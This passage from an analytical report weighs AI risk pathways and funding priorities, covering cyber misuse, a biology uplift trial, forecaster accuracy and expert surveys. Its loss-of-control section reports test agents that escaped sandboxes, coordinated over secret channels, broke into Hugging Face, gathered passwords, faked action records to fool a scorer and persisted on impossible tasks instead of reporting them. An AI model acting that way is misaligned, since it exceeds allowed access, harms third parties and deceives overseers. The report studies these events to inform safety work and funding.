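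Anthropic was most surprised by how quickly AI had become useful at this scale. It was also surprising that the group relied overwhelmingly on publicly available security software and wrote programs mainly to connect it to the AI. SaferAI's pilot study had asked experts how likely a gang was to create working malware, a step these attackers largely avoided.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has better evidence about what AI systems can do, though not about what attackers do with them. Like METR, it measures time horizons, in this case for hacking tasks at 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated the horizon was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the horizon multiplies by about 2.8 in a year, and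 at the second by about 5.9.

Two new systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI says its fitted curve isn't a prediction, but anyone who had planned around it would have underestimated both systems. As with Cybench, the tests are also becoming too easy to measure further progress, since Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

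AISI also tests whether AI can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It completed an attack on a second network, which no system had done before, in three of ten. These tests are closer to a full pathway than a set of puzzles, but the AI starts with access to the network and nobody is defending it. In the espionage campaign, the attackers had to gain access and deal with defenders, and fewer than half of their targets had confirmed intrusions.

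Neither source measures the increase in yearly losses, which SaferAI's formula is supposed to produce. Estimating that increase would require following losses among organisations like the hospital over several years and separating the effect of AI from other changes.

### Biological misuse

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the fairest test of the three pathways. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic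 sequence.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. Their forecast was specific enough to be tested, and it was wrong. The work was harder than they expected, and AI gave no visible advantage on the main outcome.

The trial also tests an assumption behind forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had raised their risk estimates for AI that matches top virologists on a test, as OpenAI's o3 apparently did. Participants in the trial's AI group had access to o3 from the first day. A system can evidently pass a difficult biology test without enabling many beginners to do the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from AI, because they can recognise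 a wrong answer and know what to ask next. If so, a high score may still indicate a greater risk from trained biologists who use AI.

The result is also relevant to Righetti and Halstead's estimate, which assumes a rise of ten percentage points in the share of undergraduates who can synthesise a virus. About four in five participants in the trial were undergraduates. The trial's counts give a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI from ten points worse to seven points better, so a ten-point increase looks unlikely for these models and tasks.

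The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, the share who finished would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting that change. There were also signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the rate without AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

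The participants' opinions were unexpected too. Both groups called YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

These results are only weak evidence about the AI models of 2026. Participants got GPT-5 only six weeks into the trial and never had access to later models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. More practised users with newer systems might do much better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

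Other limits point the opposite way. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do both, then make something dangerous and release it. These later steps remain untested. Repeating the trial with current models would be expensive, but a biosecurity funder would learn far more from it than from another benchmark score.

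### Loss of control

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, without many of the safeguards that its customers' systems have. The agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

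The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research sent researchers to OpenAI to find out why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Some steps of the published threat models took place, and others did not.

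| Step in earlier threat models | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training rewards behaviour that the designers don't want | OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex cheating |
| Agents gather access and resources because these are useful for many goals | They did, mostly to help one another pass the tests |
| Agents deceive their overseers | They tried to fool an automated scorer; investigators found no reasoning about fooling people |
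| Agents seek lasting power | Neither investigation established this |
| People can't regain control | Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |

#### Where the trouble started

The best-known threat models start with AI systems in use rather than in a test. Carlsmith's premises concern systems that people have put to use. In *AI 2027*, the danger begins inside a company, with an agent that does the company's research. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the agents have already spread around the world by the time the players learn what they are.

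People who run tests had given the problem more thought. In 2025 AISI released a benchmark for signs that AI systems could copy themselves, and later a toolkit for testing agents safely. OpenAI's technical report lists risks its controls were meant to address, including uncontrolled network traffic, connections to forbidden destinations and too little visibility into what a model was doing online. OpenAI's engineers had therefore anticipated the general form of an escape, but the report's list doesn't include agents working together, which turned out to be central to the incident.

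Tests of hacking ability are, in hindsight, an obvious place for trouble, because developers choose their most capable models, ask them to break into systems, and remove safeguards to measure their full abilities. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Anthropic made disclosures about its own models in the same month, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

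#### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. A month earlier, in late July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test.

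The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test did not make the check they expected. They could have submitted their answers on the first day, and the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the independent investigation, still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver. The motive changed within weeks and the two main accounts still describe it differently, which matters to anyone matching a threat model to a motive.

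In both accounts, the agents had narrower aims than in most stories about AI takeover. They were trying to pass a test, and many were also trying to help other agents pass theirs. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment but still joined it.

Both technical causes in the DeepMind review seem to have contributed. OpenAI says training reinforced cheating, which fits specification gaming. It also believes the unauthorised messages began when agents carried over habits from other training, where they were supposed to cooperate. That looks more like goal misgeneralisation, because cooperation was correct in the original setting.

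The incident is also relevant to the disagreement between the DeepMind reviewer and the critic who expected AI to mislead people out of habit, without reasoning about it. The agents reasoned explicitly about faking records of their actions, and investigators found small-scale fakes in about 7% of the records they examined. This evidence only slightly favours the reviewer, because the fakes were intended for a scorer and because investigators who read an agent's reasoning will find planned deception more easily than unplanned deception.

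#### Cheating or power-seeking?

Suppose one analyst believes that advanced agents will come to seek lasting power, and another believes that agents trained hard to pass tests will do almost anything to pass them. Both could have predicted the July 2026 event. If the event was 60% likely on the first view and 40% likely on the second, someone who gave the first view a 20% chance and the second 80% should raise the first to 27%.

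The details give the second analyst considerable support. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Many of the unsolved tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents kept going instead of reporting the problem. OpenAI later found that agents in the same test were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models.

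The first analyst can reply that the agents collected access and passwords useful for almost any purpose, as theories of power-seeking predict. More capable agents with a longer-term goal might do the same more carefully.

To decide between the two views, researchers would need to know whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions and how the behaviour arose in training. METR had called for investigations to cover such questions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes, but its agreement with OpenAI left both out. The investigators had six days at the company and had to use AI tools to read most of the material. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report.

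Developers could set up a better test now. OpenAI is training agents to stop and ask for help when a task is broken. If the agents were only cheating, incidents like this should become rare once that training works and the impossible tasks are gone. If agents still build secret channels and collect passwords when their tasks are solvable, the case that they are seeking power becomes much stronger. Each analyst could publish a probability for that result in advance.

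#### What surprised people

Robot Insurgency described agents that didn't communicate, but in the real incident communication made the attack possible. Agents divided up the work, gave one another orders, and handed unfinished projects to new agents with more computing budget left. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then carried on after another posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

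*AI 2027* led readers to expect trouble once people could no longer read an AI system's reasoning. In this case the reasoning was mostly readable, but OpenAI wasn't reading it. The company says its automatic monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it hadn't applied them to these tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people at the company also missed several warnings. One team saw agents exchanging messages in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to the tests, and staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the tests. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in July didn't understand that agents were communicating. A fault tree of clever ways for agents to escape could easily omit these human failures, which are the kind of gap STPA is designed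 to find.

### How accurate have forecasters been?

The numbers in a risk model often come from forecasters, so the forecasters' record matters as much as the pathways. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Some questions were about the next few years and others about the survival of humanity, because the organisers wanted to know whether accuracy on the first kind was evidence of accuracy on the second.

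By 2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
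| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The experts did better on all four questions, but these results are correlated, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably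 more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

Simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that assumes no change will look excellent until a major change occurs, which is when an accurate forecast matters most. Still, a funder who has only one expert's forecast of a slowly changing quantity should probably compare it with the trend before relying on it.

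Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions did not predict their views on extinction. The correlations were close to zero for every long-term risk that the Institute examined. The best forecasters did not cluster around a high or a low estimate, which would have been a reason to trust that estimate. The Institute could have missed a weak correlation because it had only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

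In 2026 the Institute found that experts were still underestimating progress. *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025, so this bias isn't universal.

In the laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people in practice, whereas tournament forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Both errors matter because a risk model depends on estimates of what AI can do and how much difference that makes to the people using it. An analyst who corrects only the underestimate, by assuming that AI capabilities will arrive sooner, may end up with a worse estimate of harm.

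### What would count against a forecast of catastrophe?

People who expected rapid AI progress often also expect disaster, but their success with the first forecast doesn't necessarily support the second. Someone can think rapid progress more likely than another person does and still think catastrophe less likely. Suppose Anna gave AI a 10% chance of reaching some level of ability by 2026, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it did, for a total of 2%. Ben gave the same level of ability a 90% chance and the resulting catastrophe a 1% chance, for a total of 0.9%.

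AI then reaches that level. Ben, who thinks catastrophe unlikely, forecast AI's progress better than Anna did, yet by her own reasoning Anna should now put the risk at 20%. Nobody can tell from a mathematics medal whether her 20% or Ben's 1% is right, because they disagree about what happens after AI gains the ability.

Anna might also reconsider her 20%, since she evidently understood AI less well than she thought. But she could reasonably move it in either direction.

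A few years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about the yearly risk of one, as with rare epidemics. Someone who considers yearly risks of 2% and 0.02% equally likely should, after four years without a catastrophe, lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 48%. If the danger begins only with systems that don't exist yet, the years before them provide no evidence about it.

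A warning can also prevent the event it describes. OpenAI tightened its controls after July 2026. If no worse incident follows, the people who predicted one may have been wrong, or the company may have heeded their warnings. A correct forecast of human extinction could not be confirmed afterward, because nobody would be alive to do it.

Forecasters should still be checked. A person who expects catastrophe can say which earlier steps should appear, by when, and which of them a sceptic would not expect. If those steps repeatedly fail to appear, the forecast should lose credibility long before 2070. A sceptic can likewise name, in advance, an incident that would change their mind.

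## From risk estimates to priorities

A funder needs more than an accurate forecast of a danger to decide what to pay for. If everyone agreed that AI-assisted extortion would cost hospitals $120 million next year, a foundation would still have to choose between email filters, offline backups, research on making AI systems refuse to help criminals, and causes unrelated to hospitals. Justifying a grant from the estimate takes an argument with five premises, each requiring its own evidence.

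| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| This pathway carries much expected harm | An estimate of yearly harm with and without AI |
| This step is necessary to it | A fault tree, and a search for attacks that succeeded without the step |
| The proposed work makes the step less likely | A trial of the safeguard, or a comparison of similar cases with and without it |
| The harm doesn't return by another route | Data on what attackers did after somebody blocked them, or the cost of their next-best route |
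| No other use of the money does more | Similar estimates for rival grants, and a count of who already pays for what |

People can argue at length that a pathway is dangerous without checking the other assumptions behind a priority. In early 2025, for example, a funder might have assumed that AI-assisted hackers need to create malware, and paid for work to stop AI systems from writing it. The state hackers whom Anthropic caught that September relied mostly on public security software, so this work would hardly have hindered them.

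There is sometimes evidence that a safeguard works. A good example is OpenAI's comparison of its test agents with and without the instructions and software of its public models, though the company was assessing its own safeguards.

Funders can easily forget that a harm may recur by other means. In RAND Europe's exercise, for example, criminals could switch from FlowGPT to a rival's model.

Most of these premises can be partly true, so an analyst can give each one a number:

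harm removed per dollar = H × n × e × (1 − r) / c

Here H is the pathway's expected harm, n is the share of that harm that passes through the step, and e is the share of the harm passing through the step that the work would prevent. r is the share of the prevented harm that returns by another route, and c is the cost. If n or e is close to zero, or r is close to one, the grant prevents almost no harm, even if H is large. The funder then compares the result with the same figure for other grants.

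### Tractability and neglectedness

Detailed estimates for every possible grant would cost more than many of the grants themselves. Funders can make a rougher comparison of whole problems by asking how much harm each one causes, how much it shrinks for a given amount of work (its tractability), and how little work it already receives (its neglectedness).

Neglectedness matters because people tend to do the most useful work first. Suppose each doubling of the work on a problem removes the same share of the harm. A $1 million grant to a field that spends $2 million a year increases the work by half, which is 0.58 of a doubling. In a field that spends $100 million a year, the same grant is 0.014 of a doubling. If the two problems are equally harmful and tractable, the grant removes about 40 times as much harm in the smaller field.

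This rule of thumb can mislead. People may neglect a problem because they tried to solve it and gave up. Some projects achieve little until they reach a certain size. For example, if an inspection scheme covers only half of a country's data centres, developers may avoid inspection by using the other half.

A funder should also consider what others will soon pay for. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, AI companies have had their own reasons to buy stronger sandboxes, so a charity's contribution to sandboxing probably matters less than it would have a year earlier.

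### Two pathways with a shared step

In an invented example, a hospital can lose its patient records through two pathways. In pathway A, which has a 4% chance of succeeding each year, a gang tricks a clerk into giving away her password. In pathway B, which has a 2% chance, the gang buys a stolen password. Either way, the gang must then lock the hospital's backups.

An email filter would halve the chance that the clerk gives away her password, cutting the yearly risk by 2 percentage points. Moving some of the backups offline would halve the chance that the gang can lock them. This would cut the combined 6% risk in half, or by 3 points, but would cost three times as much as the filter.

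| Safeguard | Cost | Risk removed | Removed per $100,000 | The same, if half of A's prevented harm returns through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | $100,000 | 2 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Offline backups | $300,000 | 3 points | 1 point | 1 point |

The filter is twice as effective per dollar as the backups, even though the backups protect against both pathways. An analyst who looked only for the step that the most pathways share would have recommended the backups instead.

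However, gangs that can't trick the clerk may buy a password instead. If half of the harm that the filter prevents returns this way, the risk from bought passwords rises from 2% to 3%, and the filter removes only 1 percentage point overall. The backups work as well as before, because a gang with a bought password still has to lock the backups. The two safeguards then remove the same amount of risk per dollar, and if more than half of the harm returns, the backups remove more.

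The comparison per dollar assumes that the hospital has a good use for the money it saves. If it has $300,000 and nothing else to spend it on, it should choose the backups, which remove 3 points, while the filter removes at most 2.

An organization that can afford both the filter and the backups shouldn't add their results, because they would stop some of the same attacks. If half the harm returns, the filter alone removes 1 point and the backups alone remove 3, but together they remove only 3.5.

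### When to pay for information

The hospital's choice depends on how many gangs would switch to bought passwords, and a funder could pay someone to find out. Suppose a foundation has $3 million to spend on hospitals like this one. It can buy offline backups for ten hospitals, which would prevent 0.3 successful attacks a year, or filters for thirty. It thinks that either 20% or 80% of the harm prevented by the filters would return as gangs switched, and that the two are equally likely. The filters would prevent 0.48 attacks a year in the first case and 0.12 in the second, an average of 0.3, the same as the backups.

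If a study could reveal the true share, the foundation would buy filters when it is 20% and backups when it is 80%. The average would rise to 0.39. The foundation could spend up to about $690,000 of its $3 million on the study and still expect to prevent as many attacks as it would without the study.

A study that gives the right answer only 80% of the time is worth less, and the foundation should pay at most about $460,000 for it. Delay can lower the value even more. If the safeguards would be useful only for the next five years and a perfect study takes one of those years, the study is worth only about $115,000.

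The study has no value for this decision if no plausible answer would change it. A foundation already sure that less than half of the harm returns should buy the filters without the study. The same applies to much more expensive research. Repeating the laboratory trial of AI and biology beginners with current models would be most useful to a funder whose grants would depend on the result.

Other people may also be able to use the answer. If ten foundations face the same choice, the study could be worth paying for even if it costs more than any one of them would gain. But each can wait for another to pay, so such useful studies may be neglected.

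### How 272 experts ranked the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which experts from 37 countries compared 24 kinds of AI risk. The core researchers, who work at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons and could revise their answers.

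For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in costs, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
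|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the pressure on companies and countries to release unsafe systems to get ahead. Only 0.05 points separate the top risk from the fifth, so the order of the top five means very little.

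Under "business as usual", which assumes that nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same events caused all of the catastrophes, it could be as low as 22%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined figure, and they think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

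In the other scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The experts lowered their estimates for every risk but still gave each of the 24 at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risks that stayed above 10% were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

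The size of each fall is an uncertain measure of tractability. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the one for power centralisation fell by about two-fifths. The researchers say they can't tell whether the experts thought some risks were easier to reduce or whether the larger risks simply had further to fall. They also described the mitigations very briefly, so the experts may have pictured different policies, and nobody estimated what any of the mitigations would cost.

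MIT's Sloan School of Management announced that the risks were "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The paper makes a similar comparison, citing dam safety guidelines, but warns that its percentages are averages of experts' beliefs rather than measured frequencies. Small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They thought AI users and the public were highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among industries, they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

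Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation has the same gap, since passengers suffer in a crash that engineers and regulators are supposed to prevent. Mandatory standards and liability give engineers and regulators strong reasons to act, but comparable rules for AI are new or missing. A funder might therefore do more good by helping to design such rules than by teaching the public to be careful. The ratings don't show whether this is so, because the researchers combined three meanings of responsibility: who can act, who should act and whose failure would let the harm happen. An expert could rate a developer as highly responsible because it has a duty to act, even if no grant would change what it does.

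One participant, writing about discrimination by AI systems, objected to making developers more responsible than users. The participant argued that if knife makers were liable for knife crime, they would make blunt knives and criminals would use clubs. The claim that people will do harm with another tool if one is restricted may be true for some kinds of AI misuse, but the study didn't measure how often people who can't use one AI system turn to another.

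The researchers argue that safeguards on an AI model can reduce several risks at once, because the same model may help people produce malware, propaganda and weapons. The model is then a shared step, like the hospital's backups. A funder would still need to know what the safeguards cost and whether people could switch to a model without them. The safeguards would also do little about power centralisation, which the researchers attribute largely to market structure and think competition policy, labour protections and governance should address.

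### Which research 53 experts would fund

A funder who has chosen a risk to address must still find work that reduces it. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, mainly people who had published papers in those areas, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of the participants worked at universities, and most of the others worked in industry or at non-profit organisations.

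Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to say how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area they knew:

- **Importance:** solving its main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses.
- **Tractability:** an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

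O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
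| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 41 | Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

Four of the top five areas had only three or four ratings on each scale. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting new abilities had given it a 4 instead of a 5, that area would have come third. The result for monitoring agents is more reliable, because nine people rated that area and largely agreed. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, which came sixth, and they agreed even more closely.

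The summary of O'Brien and colleagues mentions eight areas that respondents considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, although the corresponding table has nine:

- controlling access to models
- securing the supply chain
- understanding how language models reason
- preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers
- protecting model weights
- isolating the computers that run models
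- detecting tampered models and training data
- finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal
- using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones

The researchers suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years, perhaps with government money. This is plausible, particularly for security engineering, but they didn't ask what $100 million would achieve, and a low rating for a small budget isn't evidence that a large one would work.

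The list of the 15 most promising areas has a similar inconsistency. The stated criterion was an average of at least 4 on both scales, but two of the 15 fall short on tractability, and two other areas that meet the criterion are missing. One of the two that fall short, understanding how language models reason, also appears in the table of important but hard areas. A funder should consult the full results instead of relying on either short list.

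The score also doesn't measure harm prevented per dollar. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that an effect would be significant, not how large it would be. They could have given a 5 both to an area that would reduce the risk by 10% and to one that would reduce it by 60%.

### Why the two rankings differ

The Delphi study ranks dangers and the survey ranks research, but a funder could accept both rankings and still lack several parts of the argument for a grant.

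| Premise | Delphi study | Research survey |
|---|---|---|
| Much expected harm | The main subject, but without a baseline | Each area's effect on severe harm in general |
| A necessary step | Not asked | Not asked directly |
| Work that makes the step less likely | Only a general mitigation scenario | Whether $10 million would bring research progress |
| No return by another route | Not asked | Not asked |
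| No better use of the money | No costs | A comparison of technical research areas only |

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is, and they propose another Delphi study on those questions. Peter Slattery, one of Saeri's co-authors, describes the ranking in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* as a list of things that "experts think are worth paying attention to now". That is a sensible use for the ranking, and a more modest one than deciding where grants should go.

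The two groups also used different thresholds. The Delphi study's death threshold for a catastrophic outcome is 10,000 times the research survey's threshold for a severe one, but its financial threshold is only ten times as high. An area of research could be excellent at preventing accidents that kill a few hundred people but make little difference to events that could kill a million.

The rankings can diverge. Power centralisation, for example, was among the top five risks in the Delphi study, but research on reducing power concentration isn't in the survey's ranking because too few people rated it. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research are missing for the same reason, although most of *AI 2027* depends on that automation. Some possible remedies weren't in the survey at all because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and policy. A funder who mistook these absences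 for low scores could neglect a serious risk because of who happened to answer the survey.

The survey also didn't measure neglectedness directly. Asking about an additional $10 million captures some of it, since extra money should do less in a crowded field, but respondents may not have known how much others were spending. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tests of dangerous capabilities have too little funding for their importance, and mention that five of the 31 respondents who favoured this work named a lack of money for top talent as the main obstacle. That is weak evidence for the conclusion, and a count of existing grants would be better.

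The missing baseline in the Delphi study makes it harder to tell how much harm working on AI could prevent. In a comment on Slattery's post about the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI might only have become associated with risks that already existed.

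A participant in the study raised a similar question about a statistical estimate of kidney function, which can overestimate how healthy some patients' kidneys are and so may keep them from getting transplants. The participant asked whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond the number expected with the most plausible alternative, such as an expensive blood test that some patients' insurance might not cover. The second count is the relevant one for a funding decision.

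### Overlap, selection and what is easy to measure

Both lists contain overlapping categories. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". They say that the first category is about what a system can do and the second about how people use it, and that finer categories would have made the survey too long. That is reasonable for a survey, but a funder who added up the rows would count some deaths twice.

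Ranking competitive dynamics as a separate risk causes further double counting. In the Burnham article, Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". In a threat model it would be an early step that many pathways share, so ranking it alongside cyberattacks means ranking a cause alongside one of its possible effects.

Overlap between entries affects the ranking in the research survey. Tests of hacking ability and work on measuring cyber threats from advanced AI are separate entries in the top ten, though a single project could cover both. A subject split into many entries can take more of the top places than an equally promising subject with only one. O'Brien and colleagues consulted about 15 experts on the list and admit that the final choices were subjective. Respondents suggested 16 more research directions.

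The choice of respondents is a larger problem, because in both studies people mostly rated their own fields. Only 34 of the Delphi experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, for example, and people who work on a risk may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues accept this and add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, but they argue that general forecasters lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that margin is wide enough to include a true risk of 2% when the experts said 15%.

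All the experts in the Delphi study saw the full list and could choose the three risks that concerned them most, which gives a partial check on the severity ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and power centralisation second, with 24%, so their high positions by severity don't depend only on specialists. But overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth on this question and only twentieth by severity. The study suggests that people may have chosen risks that came easily to mind, or that they cared about something the severity scale missed.

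O'Brien and colleagues were less able to check for bias because their survey was anonymous. They asked people to rate only areas they knew, hoping that researchers in every field would exaggerate the importance of their own work by about the same amount. But when an area has only three ratings, one enthusiast can raise its overall score considerably.

Harms that people can easily picture also have an advantage. Saeri and colleagues say their severity levels may be easier to imagine for attacks than for gradual social change. The advantage evidently wasn't decisive, since inequality and power centralisation both stayed above 10% with mitigation. The scale didn't cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it is unimportant.

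The research survey favours measurable work more directly, because its definition of tractability includes the word "measurable". Nine of the 15 most promising areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while theoretical work mostly ranks near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues reply that they chose the budget and time limit to give funders practical near-term advice, and that they listed important but difficult areas separately.

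The wording doesn't explain the whole result. Respondents also rated many of the tests highly for importance, which has nothing to do with measurement, and gave some theoretical areas only 2 or 3. The wording probably matters more for security. Controlling access to models got the same importance rating as tests for deception, 4.75, but ranked 41 places lower because of its tractability score.

Testing an AI system for dangerous abilities helps prevent an attack only if somebody acts on the results. Before paying for a new test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, a funder could ask the developer and the regulator what they would do if it could. If neither would do anything differently, the money may be better spent on improving access controls, even though they ranked 44th.

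## How developers and regulators use threat models

Several AI developers have written safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a test shows that a model has become dangerous. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The threat model behind a threshold explains why that ability matters more than another, so a mistake in the threat model will also affect the tests and the safeguards.

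### From a pathway to a rule

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each area that OpenAI follows most closely, its staff write a threat model, which an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves. In cybersecurity, the chain runs roughly like this:

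| Link | OpenAI's cyber category at the "High" level |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Attackers automate the attacks they already make and launch many more of them |
| Bottleneck | The steps that now limit how many attacks people can run |
| Threshold | A model can run whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or can find and exploit useful software flaws automatically |
| Test | Automated hacking tests, with longer investigations by experts if needed |
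| Safeguard | Tighter security around the model, protection against misuse before release, and protection against the model itself before large-scale use inside OpenAI |

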